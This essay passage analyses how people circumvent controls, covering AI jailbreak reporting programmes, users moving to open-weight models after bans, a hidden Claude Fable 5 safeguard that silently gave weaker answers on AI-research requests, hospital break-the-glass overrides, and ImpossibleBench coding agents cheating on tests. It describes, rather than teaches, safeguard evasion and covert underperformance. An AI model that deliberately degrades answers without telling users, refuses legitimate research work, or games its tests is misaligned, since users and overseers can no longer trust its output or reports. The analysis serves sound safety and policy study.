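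In aviation, NASA publishes what it learns from reports but conceals who sent them. The AI companies running these programmes know who sent each report and can keep the findings secret. Secrecy protects the public while a jailbreak still works, but afterwards it mainly prevents outsiders from learning how often safeguards fail and how long companies take to fix them.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid learning about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. A company that ignores a report has less of a record, so liability for known dangers may discourage companies from looking for them.

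The two critics have an interest in more outside testing, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, an organisation that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper's unanswered email is a single case. But much of their argument rests on the published rules of the companies' programmes, which anyone can check. They also acknowledge an exception, a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks that Anthropic opened after the dispute over Fable 5. It doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no secrecy agreement, lets them publish once they have agreed on the timing, and allows them to alert other companies.

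### Where banned users go

Banning people may displace their activity to another route or product. For example, they can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The model's developer cannot read their requests or ban them, and users with enough skill can retrain the model to refuse less.

Suppose a company bans 1,000 people for harmful requests and 400 of them switch to an open-weight model. The company's records will show 1,000 fewer offenders, but only 600 people have stopped. The ban may still have reduced the danger from the other 400 if the open model is much less capable. If it is about as useful for their purposes, the ban has mainly made their activity invisible to everyone else.

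There is little public data on how often this happens, because a company's records of a user end when the user leaves. Download counts don't show whether someone came from another product or why, and many people choose open models for privacy, cost or research. The chat logs that Kireyev studied show that refusals made some users more likely to stop, but not where those users went. Danaher and colleagues found that piracy rose when NBC's programmes left iTunes, which shows that displacement can be large, but downloading a television programme is very different from running an AI model.

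A survey could ask people who were refused or banned what they used next, though those with harmful aims would have reason to lie. Users with legitimate aims might be more forthcoming, but a company also loses evidence when they leave. If the pharmacist gets an answer about fatal doses from an open model, the company that refused the question loses a record of its false positive.

### A limit that users could not see

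Secrecy can also prevent users from knowing that they have met a control. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard against requests for help with developing advanced AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would still respond to such a request but deliberately give a less effective answer. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page system card, but the model did not notify users when it happened. The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

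Researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

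*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives the company's explanation. People can tell when a visible safeguard has blocked them and can keep changing a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It then called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

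The argument has some force, because an attacker who can't tell a failed attempt from a successful one has trouble finding the edge of a safeguard, so the developer needs a smaller safety margin around it. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives after the change, which fits the argument. But the secrecy was least effective against the best-equipped rivals, since a large AI company could have compared Fable 5's answers with those of other models, and the system card had described what to look for.

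Hidden false positives may be rarer, but each one can do more harm. A user who sees a block can try another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. Users can't complain about a safeguard they haven't noticed, so Anthropic would have received little evidence of the safeguard's errors. The 0.03% figure doesn't measure how often those errors occurred, because it combines justified interventions with mistakes.

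The policy also made other evidence about the model less reliable. An outside researcher testing how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have measured the safeguard instead of the model's ability. Anyone who got a poor answer about AI development could suspect sabotage, even if the model had made a mistake.

Making the safeguard visible solved these problems but did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict AI research at all. Willison welcomed the change but said dropping the restriction would be much better.

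### When penalties and secrecy help

Penalties do deter some people. After Facebook deleted comments by the users it studied, its software detected fewer violations from them. Banning an attacker's account at least wastes the attacker's time, and may cost money if a new account requires payment or proof of identity. The FAA also keeps its power to punish, and considers whether a violation was deliberate and whether other pilots need deterring. A company can likewise punish clear attempts to cause harm while protecting people who report their own workarounds.

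Secrecy is easiest to justify while a jailbreak still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should not publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, since attackers could use it to obtain dangerous information. They cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Under their proposal, independent experts could also review how a company graded a jailbreak report.

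Computer security has used similar delays for decades. CERT/CC, a coordination centre founded in 1988, receives reports of software flaws, tells the affected companies and publishes an advisory once a fix is available. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. The tool will work only if AI companies respond to the reports.

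The delay works less well for open-weight models, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a jailbreak for one of these models may help attackers for as long as anyone runs the old copies. Keeping it secret indefinitely would leave the people who rely on the model unaware of the weakness, and attackers might still discover it.

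## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

An organisation that knows how people circumvent a control still has to decide what to change. In *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore*, Beerepoot and van de Weerd (2018) developed a method for this decision and tried it on one ward of a Dutch hospital. In 22 hours of interviews and observation, they found twelve workarounds. In one, a senior medical student logged in every morning as one of the physicians, because the student's own account allowed little more than viewing records.

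### From a workaround to a repair

Their method and the diagnosis in the earlier section fit together as five steps.

1. **Record the circumvention and its context.** Note who does it, where their work departs from the procedure and what led up to it. Include harmless cases. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory encourages hospitals to report workarounds that prevented harm.
2. **Judge what the actor gained.** Beerepoot and van de Weerd rate each workaround's effect on time, cost, quality and flexibility. Nurses on the ward had to check certain medicines in pairs, but the second nurse sometimes gave a personal code without looking. This saved time and left the second nurse free for other work, but a mistake could go unnoticed.
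3. **Diagnose the fault.** The student had the seniority to do the work but no account that permitted it, so a real need had no legitimate route.
4. **Choose a repair.** The hospital could create a new type of account for senior students. It could also watch for borrowed logins and forbid them, but this would take a lot of staff time and stop the students from doing their work.
5. **Measure the result.** Count the harmless actions that the control still blocks and the harmful ones that it now lets through, and look for circumvention by other routes. With the new accounts, the hospital would check whether students still borrowed logins and whether any of them misused their new permissions.

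The study shows that a manager could use the method to reach decisions, and that he learned of repairs he had not known were possible. It ended before Beerepoot and van de Weerd could find out whether the hospital had made any of the changes, so it doesn't show whether the repairs worked.

Each repair can fail in its own way, so the check depends on the repair.

| Fault | Repair | Example | Check |
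|---|---|---|---|
| The control blocks harmless actions | A narrower rule | Allow searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs | Plant dangerous requests close to the new boundary |
| It measures the wrong thing | A better measure | Score a coding agent on tests it has not seen | Have someone inspect a sample of the work that passed |
| Complying costs too much | A cheaper way to comply | Let a classifier approve routine commands, as in Claude Code's auto mode | Plant dangerous commands and time honest work |
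| A real need has no legitimate route | A sanctioned exception | Emergency override, or verified access for professionals | Audit uses for abuse and count the honest people it turns away |
| The control is sound and the actor wants what it forbids | A stronger barrier | Cut a test environment off from the internet | Count new false positives and look for the same activity elsewhere |
| The control prevents too little harm to justify its burden | Removal | Stop locking the medical records of every hospital employee | Watch for the harm that the control was meant to prevent |

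Circumvention alone cannot reveal the fault in the last row. Somebody has to estimate separately how much harm the control prevents.

The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* argues for a removal of this kind. Some American hospitals put an extra lock on the records of all employees who are also patients, so anyone treating them has to authenticate again and give a reason. The AMA points out that federal privacy law does not require this for every employee, and suggests locking only the records of employees who ask. The AMA represents doctors, who have to complete the extra step, and it gives no figures on how often staff pry into colleagues' records. A hospital that followed its advice could check the effect by comparing unexplained views of employees' records before and after the change.

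### Breaking the glass

Hospitals have long used one sanctioned exception, the emergency override. Their computer systems normally let staff open only the records their role requires. In an emergency, a doctor may need the record of a patient the system doesn't link to them. The override gives the doctor access and logs it. It is usually called "break the glass", a name that *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* traces to breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

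*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes how break-the-glass access works at a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law allows only a defined group of professionals to open genetic reports. When anyone else tries, a window warns them about the law and the possible consequences. They can give up, or go ahead after choosing a reason: that they belong or should belong to the group, that they need the report urgently, or a reason they type in.

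Other systems add further limits. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), lists some common ones, such as asking for the user's password again, opening only part of the record and ending access after a set time. Patients Know Best's *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes a system in which access lasts until the user logs out. A registered patient gets an email, and the organisation's privacy officer gets a report. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a system that would use evidence of the emergency to decide how much to disclose. It might show a doctor an unconscious patient's allergies but not their psychiatric notes.

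Each limit makes abuse harder but also slows down the doctor. Typing a password takes only seconds, but a bleeding patient could die while several people approve the doctor's access. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) recommends that kind of approval for emergency access to an organisation's computer systems, and it may be sensible when a server fails.

The override replaces a hidden workaround with a recorded one, which is useful only if somebody reads the records. A doctor who borrows a colleague's login leaves a false record of who opened the file. If the doctor uses the override instead, the system records their name, the time and the reason.

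### Who reads the log

HL7, a health-data standards body, includes an audit record of each emergency override in its model for health record systems. Norway's security code for the health sector also requires hospitals to follow up every override as a deviation, according to Hystad. Following up every override is practical only while there are few of them. If each review takes five minutes, 180 overrides take 15 hours to review, but 33,577 take about 2,800 hours.

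In 2018, HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, reported that 85 employees had opened a well-known patient's record without being involved in the patient's care. The Dutch privacy regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019) that the hospital logged every access properly, but that its policy was to check the logs of only six randomly chosen patients a year. The regulator ruled this insufficient and called for systematic checks focused on the greatest risks. It fined the hospital €460,000 in *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019).

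The regulator did not say whether the 85 had used the emergency button. Many may not have needed it, because the hospital had found that many of its employees had too much access. An audit that looks only at overrides would miss anyone with ordinary access who reads a record out of curiosity.

Software can reduce the number of records that people have to review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes using software to find a reason for each access, such as an appointment with the patient, so that people check only the unexplained ones. The University of Michigan's health system had logged over 4 million records in one week, too many for people to read. In a Norwegian trial that Hystad describes, software analysed 7.3 million accesses and gave 150 of them an especially high suspicion score. The hospital passed 29 to managers.

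It probably missed a great deal. In two Norwegian surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Logging can also deter legitimate reading. In one survey, 5.1% said they had at least once avoided reading something they should have read because the system would record it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them. A hospital that audits more aggressively may therefore catch more prying but also deter more doctors from reading what they need.

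### When the exception becomes routine

Norwegian hospitals have two kinds of override, one for emergencies and a general one for legitimate needs that were not foreseen when the access rules were written. In one month at eight hospitals, staff used the emergency override 67 times and the general one 54,096 times, or 17% of all the times they opened a record. Hystad found a similar pattern at another hospital trust in August and September 2013, when only 180 of 33,577 overrides were for emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites another Norwegian study, in which about 45% of users had opened records by authorising themselves.

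The reasons recorded for overrides at Hystad's trust suggest what the access rules had left out. Five reasons accounted for 87% of the overrides: quality control, enquiries from a patient's clinician, follow-up work, requests for documents from authorities and insurers, and enquiries from patients. Secretaries made about a third of all overrides, averaging 20 each over the two months, compared with about 8 for senior doctors. Most of this is ordinary office work that an access rule could allow for in advance.

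Routine use also makes the reasons less reliable. At one Oslo hospital, a third of the most frequent users did not choose a reason deliberately. In Porto, one professional chose "urgent" 134 times in four years and almost never chose anything else. All of these cases could have been urgent, but someone who sees the same window every week has an incentive to click the same answer. Hospitals have a similar problem with the locked cabinets that dispense medicines. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing* cites research in which nurses often skipped the pharmacist's check by overriding the cabinets when nothing was urgent. Possible causes included queues and confusion about when an override was allowed.

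Forbidding routine overrides would leave the secretaries unable to answer insurers' letters. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, concludes that access rules should follow the process of care. For example, a system could open a patient's record for the secretary answering a letter about that patient. Few people would then need the general override, and an auditor could review each remaining use.

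Adding more reasons to the menu is easier but achieves less. The researcher who studied the eight hospitals used the logs to recommend six new reasons. The system at Hystad's trust had equivalents of four of them, yet staff still overrode it thousands of times a month. When Hystad asked a panel of users to rank the problems, they ranked the shortage of automatic access rules first and the shortage of suitable reasons second, though they agreed only weakly on the order.

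### What a narrower filter would cost

A narrower rule usually lets through some harmful actions that the old one stopped. To decide whether this is acceptable, an operator has to compare the two kinds of error, harmful requests allowed and legitimate requests blocked. Take the hypothetical filter from the earlier section, which screens 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them malicious. Suppose a narrower version would block far fewer legitimate requests but also slightly fewer malicious ones. As before, 80% of blocked malicious users and 20% of blocked legitimate users try again. Suppose also that every legitimate retry succeeds and 62.5% of malicious retries do.

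| | Strict filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked at first | 900 | 850 |
| Malicious requests finally stopped | 450 | 425 |
| Malicious requests that succeed | 550 | 575 |
| Legitimate users turned away | 3,960 | 396 |
| Legitimate users who take a detour | 990 | 99 |

Suppose a detour causes a legitimate user 1 unit of harm and being turned away causes 5. The strict filter then causes legitimate users 3,960 × 5 + 990 = 20,790 units of harm, and the narrow one causes them 2,079. The narrow filter prevents 18,711 units of harm to legitimate users but lets 25 more malicious requests succeed. It is the better choice if one malicious success causes less than 18,711 ÷ 25, or about 748, units of harm.

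If the requests are for insults or pirated song lyrics, a success probably does much less than 748 units of harm, and the operator should narrow the filter. But if the unit is a dollar and one success in 100,000 leads to a disaster costing $1 billion, each success costs $10,000 on average. That is more than 13 times the threshold, so the operator should keep the strict filter even though it turns away ten times as many honest people.

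The number of workarounds is therefore not enough to answer the question. The strict filter causes ten times as many workarounds by legitimate users, but that count doesn't measure the harm done when a malicious user succeeds. It is also a poor measure of the burden on honest users, because workarounds make up only 990 of the 20,790. Most of the burden falls on people who give up and leave no further trace.

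The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimate of 25 extra successes. If the true number were 50, the threshold would be about 374. An operator who tested each filter with 100 planted dangerous requests could easily miss the difference between blocking 90% and blocking 85%, while 1,000 requests would usually reveal it. For catastrophic harms, the probability itself may be a guess. A severity scale for jailbreaks can help rank the dangers, but it doesn't put a number on the harm from a success.

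An operator may also have better options than these two filters. If half of the people whom either filter turns away could use an approved route at a cost of 1, and attackers could not use it, the threshold would fall to about 463, making the strict filter worth keeping against less serious harms. The strict filter would still let 550 of the 1,000 malicious requests succeed, so an operator who fears a catastrophe also needs a stronger barrier.

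### Rewarding people who break rules

Repairing a control because people got around it may look like rewarding them, and may encourage others to do the same. Safety regulators such as the FAA deal with this by judging the control and the person separately. A good repair also helps people who complied. On the Dutch ward, for example, the new accounts would go to every senior student, including any who had waited for a physician to log in.

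The objection is stronger against an organisation that changes only the rules people break. Staff would learn that they have to break a rule to get it changed. People who comply with a burdensome control cause no incidents, so the organisation has to ask them about it.

### Complaints from attackers

An attacker who cannot get past a filter might try to have it loosened, for example by posing as dozens of frustrated researchers. An operator can guard against this by testing the filter in response to complaints and using the test results to decide whether to loosen it. If independent experts choose a sample of harmless requests for the test, the number of complaints cannot affect how many of those requests the filter blocks. If the people who complained supplied the sample, an attacker among them could skew the result.

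The same applies to the reasons people give for using an exception. Anyone can choose "urgent" from a menu, but some other reasons can be checked against records. In 525 overrides in Porto, users wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, which the hospital could check against the order. In another 834, users chose the reason that they belonged or should belong to the authorised group, and the hospital could check its list to see whether they did belong.

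### Many small changes

Repeatedly loosening a control can do a lot of damage even if each version is only slightly worse than the one before. Ten changes that each let through 3% more malicious requests than the last would let through 34% more in total. NASA's reviews of the space shuttle's seals failed in this way. An operator should therefore compare each new version with the original control as well as the previous one, using the same planted cases.

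Another remedy from security engineering is to make exceptions temporary. *The Data Enclave Advantage* rejects the common argument that organisations need permanently privileged accounts for emergencies, and blames a breach at Microsoft on such an account. It recommends accounts that have no privileges by default and can only request them for a limited time, with an immediate alert to the security team. Exceptions then expire instead of accumulating, though this helps little if staff renew them automatically.

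Tightening a control can also go wrong gradually. If ten patches each wrongly block a different 0.5% of legitimate requests, together they block 5%, as many as the strict filter in the example. Anthropic's patch for the Fable 5 bypass flagged more harmless coding requests. An operator can rerun the full set of harmless cases after every patch and limit how many the control may block in total. Once the control reaches that limit, a new patch has to replace an old one or be more precise.

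### Removing the motive or strengthening the barrier

Safety researchers often recommend removing people's reasons for circumventing a control before making circumvention harder, but there is little before-and-after evidence that this works better. The Porto study made a before-and-after comparison, but it measured only the effect of adding a barrier, in this case a warning. Before May 2009, nothing stopped unauthorised staff from opening genetic reports, and they did so 842 times in 18 months. Over the next 44 months, with the warning in place, they tried 5,608 times and gave up in 45% of those attempts.

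The number of successful unauthorised accesses rose from about 47 to 70 a month, but the hospital also had far more genetic reports by then. For every 1,000 reports, the number fell from roughly 16 to 9 a month, which suggests that the warning deterred some people. The fall may overstate the warning's effect, because some of those who gave up probably tried again. The three heaviest users of the override also abandoned many attempts, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that people closed the window at first and clicked through it later.

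Some of the activity may also have moved elsewhere. In 2012, the number of overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues ask whether staff had stopped needing the reports, had switched to the ready-made reasons, or were getting the same information from paper files and other programs. They could not tell from the log, so they recommend group discussions and observation, and say that nobody should use the results to punish staff.

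The ImpossibleBench experiment with coding agents, described earlier, comes closest to directly comparing a barrier with a legitimate way out. Hiding the tests reduced cheating more than letting agents report a faulty task, but it also did more harm to their performance on ordinary tasks.

A hospital could run a similar comparison. In Porto, some departments could automatically add doctors who order a genetic test to the authorised group, while others kept the warning and added a stricter audit. The hospital would then count overrides in both sets of departments, ask staff what other sources they used, and check a sample of the newly authorised accesses for prying.
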